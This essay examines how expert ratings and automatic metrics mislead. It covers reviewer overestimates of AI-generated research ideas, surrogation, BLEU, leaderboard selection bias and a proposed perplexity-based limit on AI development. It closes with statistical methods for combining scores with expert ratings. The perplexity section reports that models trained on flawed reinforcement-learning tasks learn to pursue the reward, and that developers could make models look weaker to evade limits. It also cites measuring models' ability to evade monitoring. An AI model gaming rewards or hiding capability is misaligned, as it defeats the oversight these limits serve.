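Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how well expert opinion predicts results. In an earlier study, experts had rated research ideas about language models, some written by researchers and some by an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new study randomly assigned 43 of these ideas to researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each carrying one out and writing a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. Both sets of experts used a scale from 1 to 10:

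| | Rating of the idea | Rating of the finished project |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The experts clearly preferred the AI's ideas before anyone carried them out. Afterwards they rated the human ideas higher, though with so few projects that lead could be due to chance. Ratings fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ones, and that difference is statistically reliable.

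Judging from their comments, many reviewers of the ideas had assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, and that this was hard to predict. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that hardly anyone had mentioned before. For six of the AI ideas, the researchers used automatic evaluation instead of a planned study with human raters to save time and money. Leaving those six out did not change the conclusions.

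The early ratings were also a poor guide to which ideas would do best. The correlation between an idea's overall ratings before and after someone tried it was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. The samples are small, so the true correlations could be as high as about 0.3 for the AI ideas and 0.6 for the human ones, and noise in both sets of ratings would have lowered the measured values. The AI system is now old, but that matters less than usual here because this result concerns the people who rated the ideas. Kong and colleagues still cited the study in July 2026 as evidence that promising ideas can weaken once someone tries them.

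An expert's opinion of an idea is therefore a proxy for how the work will turn out, just as a metric is. The ratings of the finished projects are proxies too, since they are also reviews and nobody yet knows whether other researchers will use the results. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* measured later use by counting citations of the 2014 submissions. Reviewers' scores correlated with citations among rejected papers that came out elsewhere, but not among accepted papers. Citations are a rough measure of use, but by that measure the reviewers were better at recognising poor papers than at finding the best ones.

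### Inconsistency, shared bias and different needs

Some disagreement between experts is random, and more judges can reduce it. If two judges' ratings have a correlation of r, the averages of two separate groups of k judges have a correlation of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For the Chinese translations, where r was 0.23, the averages of two groups of three annotators would have a correlation of about 0.47, and those of two groups of ten about 0.75. The judges have to be different people. When the translators in the first trial by Zouhar and colleagues rated the same translation twice under the usual instructions, their two ratings differed by 5.9 points, compared with 15.9 points between translators. If such differences follow bell curves, each translator's own inconsistency explains only about 14% of the variance in the difference between two translators' ratings. The rest comes from lasting differences,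 such as one translator being stricter than another, and asking one translator to rate everything again would not remove them.

Experts can agree and still be wrong. Si and colleagues averaged several reviewers' ratings for each idea, and the AI ideas still looked much better than they turned out to be. Adding more reviewers who assumed that the experiments would work would only have made the overestimate more precise. Researchers who submitted papers to NeurIPS in 2021 shared a similar bias, typically giving their papers about a 70% chance of acceptance when the conference accepted about a quarter.

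Crowd workers can share blind spots that trained people don't have. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark the errors in translations by leading systems from the 2020 WMT contest. The professionals ranked the systems substantially differently from the crowd workers and clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some automatic metrics agreed with the professionals better than the crowd workers did. Hiring more crowd workers would have made their ranking more stable without bringing it closer to the professionals'. Comparing a group's judgements with those of better-qualified judges, or with an outcome, can reveal a shared bias that measuring agreement within the group would miss.

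People can also disagree because they want different things, and then neither side is wrong. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that when co-authors ranked the papers they had written together, they disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time, although they knew the work well. An average hides such differences. A summary that lawyers rate 9 and residents rate 3 averages 6, the same as one that everybody rates 6. More ratings would make the average more precise, but an editor still couldn't use it to decide which summary to give to whom.

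Dawes describes a dispute over police bullets that was settled by separating what each bullet did, which experts could measure, from how much an injury should count, which the city had to decide. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet that was more likely to stop a gunman from firing back. Civil liberties and minority groups objected that it would cause worse injuries, and each side brought in ballistics experts. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what the bullet should achieve, and had the ballistics experts rate the available bullets on stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on how much each should count, so the researchers weighted all three equally. They found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the one in use and was less likely to injure them seriously, and the city adopted it.

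## What goes wrong when an organisation lets one score decide?

Unlike the city of Denver, an organisation that adopts a single score settles the facts and the priorities together, often when it buys or builds the metric. Its staff may never discuss either again, and over time they can forget that the score was a proxy for something else.

### Surrogation

Suppose the newspaper's publisher wants summaries that help residents follow local politics, and she tracks progress by the average automatic score. A year later, her managers report that quality has risen by four points. They reject a change readers asked for because it would lower the average. Accounting researchers call it surrogation when managers act as though a measure were the thing it represents. The term comes from *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012).

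Surrogation is different from gaming, though one can lead to the other. The American bank Wells Fargo wanted long-term relationships with its customers and measured them by cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers. Staff then opened accounts that customers had not asked for. An employee who does this is gaming the measure, because he knows that a false account doesn't build a relationship. A manager who sees the number of accounts rise and concludes that customers have become more loyal is surrogating. Punishing employees who cheat won't change the manager's mind, because he sincerely believes that more accounts mean more loyalty.

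In two experiments on how pay affects surrogation, Choi and colleagues found that people surrogated most when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategy, and less when it depended on several. Some surrogation remained when there was no bonus, and even when following the measure meant giving up money, so greed doesn't fully explain it.

Choi and colleagues favour attribute substitution as the explanation, in which people answer an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing. "Did the score go up?" is much easier to answer than "Are we serving our readers?" Using several measures probably helps because they sometimes disagree, and then the easy question no longer has a single answer. Since the fraud, Wells Fargo has switched from emphasising one measure to tracking several customer-focused ones, according to NC State's *Preventing Metrics from Replacing Your Strategy*.

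Removing bonuses isn't enough to prevent the problem. A later study, *Surrogation*, found that managers surrogate when a measure is merely present, with no pay attached, and that it takes more mental effort not to. Two other remedies have some experimental support. In a second paper, Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that managers surrogated less if they had chosen the strategy themselves, but not if they had only taken part in the discussion. Jeremiah Bentley found in 2019 that people surrogated less when they could explain their decisions in words. A newspaper could use both remedies with little effort, by letting its editors decide what the summaries are for and having them write a sentence about why they printed each one.

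The historian Jerry Muller describes a broader habit, metric fixation, in which organisations measure too much or measure the wrong things and let the numbers decide. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don’t Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* quotes him saying the problem is "not metrics, but metric fixation". The article defends metrics, arguing that the best strategies increasingly have the best metrics. Some executives encourage surrogation, which means treating the measures as the strategy. Jeff Reinking and two colleagues studied 27 managers and found that senior ones designed dashboards to make the staff below them do this. The operational managers thought that well-chosen measures improved performance. That may be true for narrow jobs that a few numbers describe well, but the study recorded the managers' impressions of performance, and people who surrogate would be expected to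 report favourably.

### A decade of BLEU

A research field can come to depend on one score even when researchers know its faults. For *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) read 769 papers from the field's main conferences between 2010 and 2020, each comparing at least two translation systems. They recorded which metrics each paper used, whether people also judged the translations, and whether the researchers tested their results for statistical significance.

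BLEU appeared in 98.8% of the papers, and 74.3% used it without any other metric or human evaluation. That share rose to 82.1% in 2019 and 2020. Better alternatives were available. Researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics during the decade, but 89% of these never appeared in another translation paper at the same conferences.

In the Japanese-to-English task of the 2020 WMT contest, an organiser who relied on BLEU alone would have picked the wrong winner. NiuTrans scored 26.6 and Tohoku-AIP-NTT scored 25.5, a 1.1-point lead that most papers would have presented as an improvement in quality. The two systems were nearly level on chrF, at 0.535 and 0.536, and the human raters put Tohoku-AIP-NTT first. A significance test would not have prevented the mistake, because NiuTrans's lead in BLEU was statistically significant.

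Researchers also compared BLEU scores that were not comparable. By 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers copied scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning the rival systems. BLEU depends on how a program splits the text into words and treats capitals and punctuation. When Marie and colleagues changed only this processing, the score of one Japanese-to-English translation rose from 25.5 to 27.8, and that of a Chinese-to-English one from 36.6 to 39.5. These increases are almost as large as the 3-point lead at which human raters are likely to see a difference too, according to Lavie and colleagues' estimate.

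The training data can have an even larger effect. Marie and colleagues trained the same English-to-German system twice. It scored 30.9 BLEU when they left out training sentences longer than 120 tokens, and 26.6 when they left out those longer than 60. Papers rarely mention this kind of filtering because it is routine, yet 38.5% of the papers from 2019 and 2020 compared systems that had used different data.

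In those two years, 38 papers (17.4%) relied on BLEU alone, copied some of the scores, did not use the standard scoring tool, ran no significance test and compared systems that used different data. If such a paper reports a gain of one point, a reader can't tell whether it came from the new method, the data or the scoring program. Many of the claimed improvements may still have been real. The survey shows that the evidence for them was weak, but it did not retest the methods.

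Surrogation explains part of this. Many papers called differences in BLEU "small" or "large" as though everyone agreed on how much a point mattered. But Marie and colleagues stress that the field knew about all of these faults, so there must be other reasons too. A researcher who stops using BLEU on her own can no longer compare her results with earlier work, and reviewers may ask for BLEU scores. One reviewer for a 2017 conference was "rather suspicious" of a paper because it reported a rival metric and no BLEU scores. So each researcher can have a good reason to keep using a metric that the field as a whole would do better to replace.

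Since 2020, Cohere and Tencent have moved to AI judges, and the WMT contest has changed its practice too, relying on human ratings in 2026. But two companies and a contest are weak evidence about the typical research paper. Replacing BLEU with an AI judge also gives a field a more accurate score, but the field may still rely on that score just as much.

### A leaderboard built on human votes

The same trouble can arise when the score comes from people. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, shows visitors two anonymous answers to their question and asks which is better. It turns the votes into a rating for each model, on a scale where a model that leads another by R points should win a share of their contests equal to

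1 / (1 + 10^(−R/400))

A lead of 20 points therefore means winning about 53% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large companies had privately tested many variants of their models on the site and could choose which results to publish. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Publishing only the highest rating is another case of the optimizer's curse. If 27 variants are equally good and the error in each rating has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average, so the company will appear to lead an equally good rival that entered only one model.

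A lead that comes from luck shrinks if the published model keeps collecting votes. But voters may also like some variants more than others. One might write longer answers or flatter voters, and choosing the highest-scoring of 27 then favours whatever wins votes, whether or not it makes the answers more useful. New votes won't correct this, since new voters are likely to have the same tastes.

The paper also found that access to the votes was uneven. It estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models had received 29.7% between them. Developers with more data can learn more about what visitors ask and prefer. The site's operators replied that any developer could submit models for private testing and that it is not unfair if some choose to test more than others. But even if every developer is allowed to test privately, the ratings would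 not be comparable if one company publishes the best of 27 attempts and another publishes the only one it made.

People already judged the answers on this leaderboard, so replacing automatic scores with human ones would not have helped. The companies had a reason to search for a high rating because customers and investors watched one published number.

### A speed limit for AI

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using a score for a much larger decision. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that companies should agree on limits to AI development based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the text has N tokens and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

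loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely options each time. Lower is better. Researchers usually report the loss, also called log-perplexity, which they measure after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text.

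Pachocki bases his case on how long this measure has stayed informative. Ordinary benchmarks stop being informative within a few years as models improve, but OpenAI has tracked the loss since its early models, and new abilities have kept appearing as it fell. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could usefully reason in steps. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which level, and Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants developers to commit to a shared limit that they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor what their models do. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, made the broader argument for limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November.

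Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The first is that it misses the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The last column is an index of general ability that Anthropic uses internally:

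| Model | Loss after pretraining | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also had similar losses, although they came out almost three years apart.

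Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game the measure. A company approaching a limit on ability wants its model to look worse than it is, the opposite of what a team wants when it enters a translation contest. According to another Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan argues that changes to the training method could worsen the loss without weakening the model, so developers would lose almost nothing by avoiding the limit.

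The third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers this the riskier stage because a model trained on flawed tasks can learn to pursue the reward instead of what its developers wanted. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) relays Anthropic's related concern that companies waiting at the limit could use the time to find better ways to train.

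Comparing companies by loss would be difficult even if nobody cheated. Loss is an average per token, and companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, so the log probabilities of its tokens sum to −900 for both. If one splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, their losses are 0.90 and 1.00. The choice of text also affects the loss, and OpenAI measured its published figures on internal code, which its competitors can't use to test their models.

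The two companies disagree less than this suggests, since neither Pachocki nor Kaplan wants one score to decide alone. Pachocki himself says perplexity has weaknesses, including that it is hard to compare between companies and doesn't count later training, and he proposes limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan also wants several measures, including a model's general ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

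They disagree mainly about how important pretraining is. Pachocki thinks that it creates a model's abilities and that later training mostly draws them out. If so, GPT-4o already had much of o3's ability in latent form, and a limit on loss would still restrict how much later training could draw out. But nobody could tell from GPT-4o's loss how much that was, and people deciding whether a model is safe to build need to know. Kaplan's figures have a weakness too, because the ability index is also a single number, and his own company calculates it.

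As of early December the proposal was still incomplete. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. The effect of a limit would depend largely on what happened when a model reached it. If reaching it only led to a closer inspection by experts, stopping GPT-4.5 would have been a harmless false alarm, but o3 would still not have been inspected, so other measures would have to catch models like o3.

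### What a public ranking can decide

A single public score protects people from favouritism, because everyone can see the rule in advance and the person in charge can't bend it to help a friend or a famous laboratory. It also gives outsiders a way to win an argument. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes how an eight-layer neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin in 2012 on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. Most researchers in the field then favoured other methods, and a committee might have taken a long time to agree that the network's approach was more promising.

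The article is an interview with Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He thinks they are badly flawed, and he has studied why they have produced progress anyway. Part of his answer is that a benchmark can rank models correctly even when the scores mean little.

ImageNet provides good evidence for this. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test images by following the original procedure as closely as they could. The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking hardly changed. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset of similar size with very different content. When they trained well-known types of model on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

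Hardt's defence therefore covers decisions that depend only on the order of clearly different systems. Suppose two models score 92% and 86% on the old images and each loses 11 to 14 points on the new ones. The first will still be ahead, because the losses differ by at most 3 points and the gap was 6. If the gap had been 2 points, the order could have changed. A buyer who required 85% would have accepted both models on the old test but neither on the new one.

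A publisher choosing between two summarising programs with very different averages can use this defence, as long as the test resembles her own meetings and the developers have not tuned their programs to it. It would not have helped anyone choose between NiuTrans and Tohoku-AIP-NTT, whose scores were too close. It also doesn't support a shared limit on perplexity, which would require the same value to mean the same thing at every company.

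A rough score can still be justified when somebody has to be excluded and there isn't time to judge everyone properly, because it protects against favouritism. WMT used AutoRank this way in 2025, applying the same published formula to Google and to little-known teams, although the formula favoured teams that had trained on similar metrics.

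## How can scores and expert judgement be combined?

The newspaper's publisher can keep her automatic score and still find out whether the summaries are getting better. She needs an editor to rate a small random sample each year, and a way to use those ratings to correct the average score.

### Correcting an average score

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many easily obtained predictions. Its simplest form estimates an average, and statisticians have long used it in surveys.

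Suppose the publisher wants to know what her editor would give last year's 1,000 summaries on average, out of 100. A program scores all 1,000, and the scores average 75. The publisher then draws five summaries at random for the editor to rate. Five is far too few in practice, but it keeps the arithmetic short:

| Summary | Program's score | Editor's rating | Rating minus score |
|---|---|---|---|
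| A | 82 | 70 | −12 |
| B | 74 | 66 | −8 |
| C | 90 | 75 | −15 |
| D | 68 | 60 | −8 |
| E | 76 | 64 | −12 |
| Average | 78 | 67 | −11 |

The program's scores are 11 points too high on average in the sample, so the publisher subtracts 11 from the average score of 75 and gets an estimate of 64. This is lower than the editor's average rating of 67 because the five summaries in the sample scored higher than usual (78 against 75) and were probably slightly better than the rest.

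This estimate is unbiased even if the score is poor, meaning that it would be right on average over many random samples. Let F be the average score of all the summaries and Y the average rating the editor would give them if she read them all. In a random sample, the average difference (rating minus score) has an expected value of Y − F. Adding F gives Y, so the score cancels out. If the program gave every summary 20 points more, the average score would be 95 and the correction −31, and the estimate would still be 64. Even random scores would give an unbiased estimate, though a less precise one.

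The sample has to be random, and its ratings can't be ones that were used to build the scoring program. The ten top-scoring summaries that the editor reads each night can't serve as the sample, because the program's errors on them are larger than usual. The method also takes the editor's ratings as the standard, so if she overrates polished writing, the estimate will have the same bias.

The correction would have helped the publisher whose managers reported a four-point rise in quality. If the average score rises from 75 to 79 but ratings in a new sample are 15 points below the scores, the corrected estimate is still 64, so the whole rise came from the metric's error.

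### How many expert ratings a score can save

A more flexible version gives the score a weight, λ:

estimate = average rating in the sample + λ × (average score of all outputs − average score in the sample)

In the example, λ = 1 gives 67 + (75 − 78) = 64, as before. With λ = 0, the estimate is the editor's average of 67, and with λ = 0.5 it is 65.5. Any weight fixed in advance gives an unbiased estimate, because the difference in brackets averages zero over random samples. The weight only affects how much the estimate varies from one sample to another.

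To find the best weight, let the ratings have a standard deviation of σ_Y and the scores one of σ_F, with a correlation of r between them. If experts rate n outputs and the program scores so many that their average is practically exact, the variance of the estimate is

(σ_Y² − 2λrσ_Yσ_F + λ²σ_F²) / n

This is smallest when λ = rσ_Y/σ_F. Substituting that weight gives

(1 − r²) σ_Y² / n

The experts' ratings alone would have a variance of σ_Y²/n, so using the score multiplies the variance by 1 − r². Variance is inversely proportional to the number of ratings, so the publisher can get the same precision with a fraction 1 − r² of the ratings:

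| Correlation r | Ratings needed to match 100 without a score | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 75 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 51 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 19 | 81% |

The weight matters most for weak metrics. If ratings and scores have the same spread, using λ = 1 multiplies the variance by 2(1 − r). At r = 0.5 the variance is unchanged, and at r = 0.3 it is 40% higher than if the publisher had ignored the program. *PPI++* (2023) fixed this weakness in the original method by choosing the weight from the data.

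### Savings in practice

In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) used automatic metrics this way, before the method had its current name, to evaluate systems that summarise texts or answer questions. This cut the cost of human evaluation by only 7% to 13%, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.26 to 0.36 by the formula above. They also proved that no other unbiased estimate could cost less, so larger savings would have required a better metric or better instructions for the human raters. Unclear instructions make ratings noisier, which lowers the correlation.

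In August 2026, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, ranked metrics by the ratings they save, using six datasets from the WMT translation contests of 2022 to 2024. They applied the method to comparisons between two systems that had translated the same texts. For each text, they subtracted one system's rating from the other's, and did the same with the metric's scores. Here r is the correlation between those two sets of differences, and a metric's saving is r² averaged over all pairs of systems:

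| Dataset | Best metric | Its saving | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2022 | MetricX | 15.5% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| English to Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 13.5% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Chinese to English, 2022 | COMET | 9.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| English to Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| Japanese to English, 2023 | CometKiwi (largest version) | 10.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| Czech to Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX | 12.4% | 7.9% | 4.3% |

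Even the best metrics reduced the number of human ratings needed by less than a fifth. On Japanese to English translation, BLEU reduced it by only 1.6%, although its average scores for the systems had a correlation of 0.94 with people's average ratings. The reduction depends on how well a metric tracks differences on individual texts, and BLEU does that badly.

AI judges have improved since those contests. The best one in the 2026 results that *Hy-MT3* reproduces had an item-level correlation of 0.736, which would suggest a saving of 54%. The real saving is probably smaller, because a correlation computed over all pairs of systems is higher when the judge detects large gaps between good and bad systems. For CometKiwi on English to Chinese, that kind of correlation was 0.60, which would suggest a saving of 36%, about twice the actual saving.

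The corrected results are also much more reliable than results from the metric alone. Gao and colleagues repeatedly drew up to 200 texts with their ratings and 800 without from datasets where people had rated every text, so they knew the true difference between any two systems. When they used only the scores of the AI judge GEMBA, their 95% confidence intervals were very narrow and contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. After the correction, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from the human ratings alone.

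Very small samples need more care because the weight and the variance estimated from them are rough. In simulations with 20 rated texts and two equally good systems, the standard test found a difference 7% to 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the differences many times to show what chance alone would produce, did so about 5% of the time.

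Having experts rate both systems on the same texts can reduce the variance of the human comparison more than any of these metrics can. In four of the six datasets, rating the systems on different texts would have increased that variance by an average of 56% to 181%, depending on the dataset. In the other two, the average increases were 16% and 18%. Using the same texts costs nothing extra, so a publisher comparing two summarising programs should do that before looking for a better metric.

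### Why the correction cannot choose a summary

The correction applies to an average, so the editor can't use it to choose which summary to print. Subtracting 11 points from every score in the example doesn't change the order of the summaries, so the program still ranks E above B, although the editor prefers B. She knows that she disagrees with the program here only because she has read both. For the 995 summaries she hasn't read, the correction shows the program's average error but not which summaries the errors affect.

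Prediction-powered estimation therefore suits the publisher, who has to choose a summarising program or check whether quality has changed since last year. She can also use it to estimate separate averages for, say, planning meetings and budget meetings, but each average needs its own random sample. Because the method only estimates averages, an editor choosing tonight's summary still has to read the candidates.

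### Spending expert time where the choice is close

If experts rate 20 translation systems equally often, they spend half their time on the bottom ten, which a buyer is unlikely to choose. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, describe ways to move that time to the strongest candidates while the evaluation is still running. Their simplest method works like this:

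1. Put the test texts in random order and have experts rate every system on the first five.
2. Rank the systems by their average rating so far.
3. Pick a system at random, with a probability proportional to 1/rank.
4. Have an expert rate that system on the next text in the order, then update the ranking and pick again until the budget runs out.

After the opening round, with 20 systems, the current leader gets about 28% of the ratings and the lowest-ranked system about 1.4%. Equal allocation would give each system 5%. Each system's ratings follow the same order of texts, so any two systems have as many rated texts in common as possible.

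The 1/rank rule follows from giving more weight to errors in higher-ranked systems. Suppose an error in a system's average rating has weight w, and the average comes from n ratings with variance σ². The system then contributes wσ²/n to the total uncertainty, and one more rating reduces that by about wσ²/n². The best allocation makes this reduction equal for all systems, so n should be proportional to √w. Zouhar and colleagues set w to 1/rank², which makes n proportional to 1/rank.

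This rule keeps spending ratings on the leader even when its lead is already safe. Another of their methods, confusion minimization, looks at how close the candidates are. It estimates the probability that two systems a and b are in the right order as

Φ( |difference in averages| / √(σ_a²/n_a + σ_b²/n_b) )

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. It then picks the system for which one more rating would raise these probabilities the most, with the top of the ranking counting more. Suppose every system has 25 ratings with a standard deviation of 15. If two leading systems are 4 points apart, there is about an 83% chance that they are in the right order, and with 100 ratings each this would rise to 97%. For a system 20 points behind the leader, the chance is already above 99.99%, so comparing those two further would waste the experts' time.

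The team tested the methods by replaying 37 WMT rating campaigns from 2023 to 2025, with an average of 15 systems and 570 texts each. Each method used only the ratings it selected, and the team compared its ranking with the one based on all the ratings, using a correlation in which mistakes near the top count most. Averaged across budgets, the correlation was 0.924 for equal allocation, 0.950 for confusion minimization and 0.951 for the 1/rank rule. The share of pairs in the wrong order, weighted in the same way, fell from about 3.8% to 2.5%. A comparison method with access to the true ranking before every choice also scored 0.951, so there may be little left to gain from a better rule.

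Compared with equal allocation, the 1/rank rule improves accuracy at the top of the ranking but reduces it further down. When mistakes anywhere in the ranking counted equally, the rule did slightly worse, at 0.885 against 0.892, so it suits a buyer who wants the best system but not a researcher who wants to know where every system stands.

Researchers can use automatic scores to choose which texts the experts see. The team used MetricX to estimate how hard each text was to translate, then put hard texts first, giving priority to those that were quick to rate. With this order, the 1/rank rule scored 0.962. Because the leading systems get further through the list than the others, the team had to correct each system's average for the difficulty of its texts. Without that correction, putting easy texts first reduced the rule's score to 0.849, worse than equal allocation, because the best systems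 had also been rated on the hardest texts.

WMT used dynamic allocation to collect the human ratings in its 2026 contest. One risk is that raters may become stricter as they see more and more good translations, which would penalise the systems they rate most often towards the end.

The editor could try something similar with her ten summaries by reading them all once, dropping those that are clearly worse, and asking a colleague for a second opinion on the two or three she finds hard to separate. Zouhar and colleagues tested whole systems rather than single texts, but the same reasoning applies, because a second opinion is most useful when it could change the decision.

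### Checks for daily use and what they cost

The developers of the summarising program should keep at least one metric out of training and use it only for checking, because training on a metric inflates its score. If the training score keeps rising while the held-out score stays flat or falls, they should stop training and ask an editor to read some summaries. The held-out metric should work differently from the one used in training, since similar metrics share many errors. For example, a team that trains on an AI judge's scores could hold out a test of whether the summary answers readers' questions.

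This check requires developers to hold out a metric they could have used to improve the system, which is a real loss if it is their best one. They also can't use it to pick the best of many versions, because that brings back the optimizer's curse and turns the held-out metric into a target. They should use it only to confirm a choice they have already made.

To choose single outputs, the editor can use two metrics and read the summaries on which they disagree. If the metrics rank two summaries in opposite orders, at least one metric must be wrong, so her judgement is especially useful there. If each metric picks its ten best summaries and the lists have six in common, she has 14 to read each night instead of ten.

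Agreement between metrics is much weaker evidence. In *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation*, Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues (2022) compared how automatic metrics and people ranked systems in nine datasets covering dialogue, image descriptions, summaries and translation. On average, two automatic metrics gave opposite orders for 20% of system pairs, while a metric and a human rating did so for 35%.

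As a rough calculation, two such metrics would each choose wrongly on 35 of 100 pairs and disagree on 20. Exactly one metric is wrong on each disagreement, which accounts for 20 of their 70 mistakes. The other 50 must come from 25 pairs on which both are wrong. The metrics are therefore wrong on about 31% of the 80 pairs where they agree, hardly better than the 35% for one metric alone. An expert who settled all 20 disagreements correctly would reduce the number of wrong choices from 35 to 25. If the metrics' mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on only about 12 pairs.

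Colombo and colleagues studied older metrics such as BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, so a word-matching metric and a current AI judge may complement each other better than those metrics do. The editor should still read some of the summaries on which her metrics agree. If she reads a summary because her metrics disagree, she also has to keep it out of the random sample that corrects the average score, since the program's errors on such summaries are not typical.

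The publisher should remeasure how well scores agree with ratings whenever something changes, such as the summarising program, the AI judge or the kind of meeting. The correction assumes that the rated summaries come from the same source as the rest, so last year's −11 may be wrong for a new program. The share of ratings saved can also change. CometKiwi saved 18.6% of the ratings on English to Chinese in 2023, the most of any metric, but only 2.5% on Czech to Ukrainian in 2024, where it ranked 22nd of 25.

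Rechecking takes more expert time than the other two steps. Suppose the differences between ratings and scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the true correction has shifted by 4 points. With 100 ratings from before the change and 100 from after it, the publisher has about an 80% chance of detecting the shift. With 20 of each, the chance is about 24%. At three minutes per summary, 100 new ratings take an editor five hours. She could spread them over 50 evenings by rating two summaries a night, chosen at random from everything the program wrote, including summaries the filter rejected. Until she finished, though, the publisher would be relying on a correction that might be out of date.
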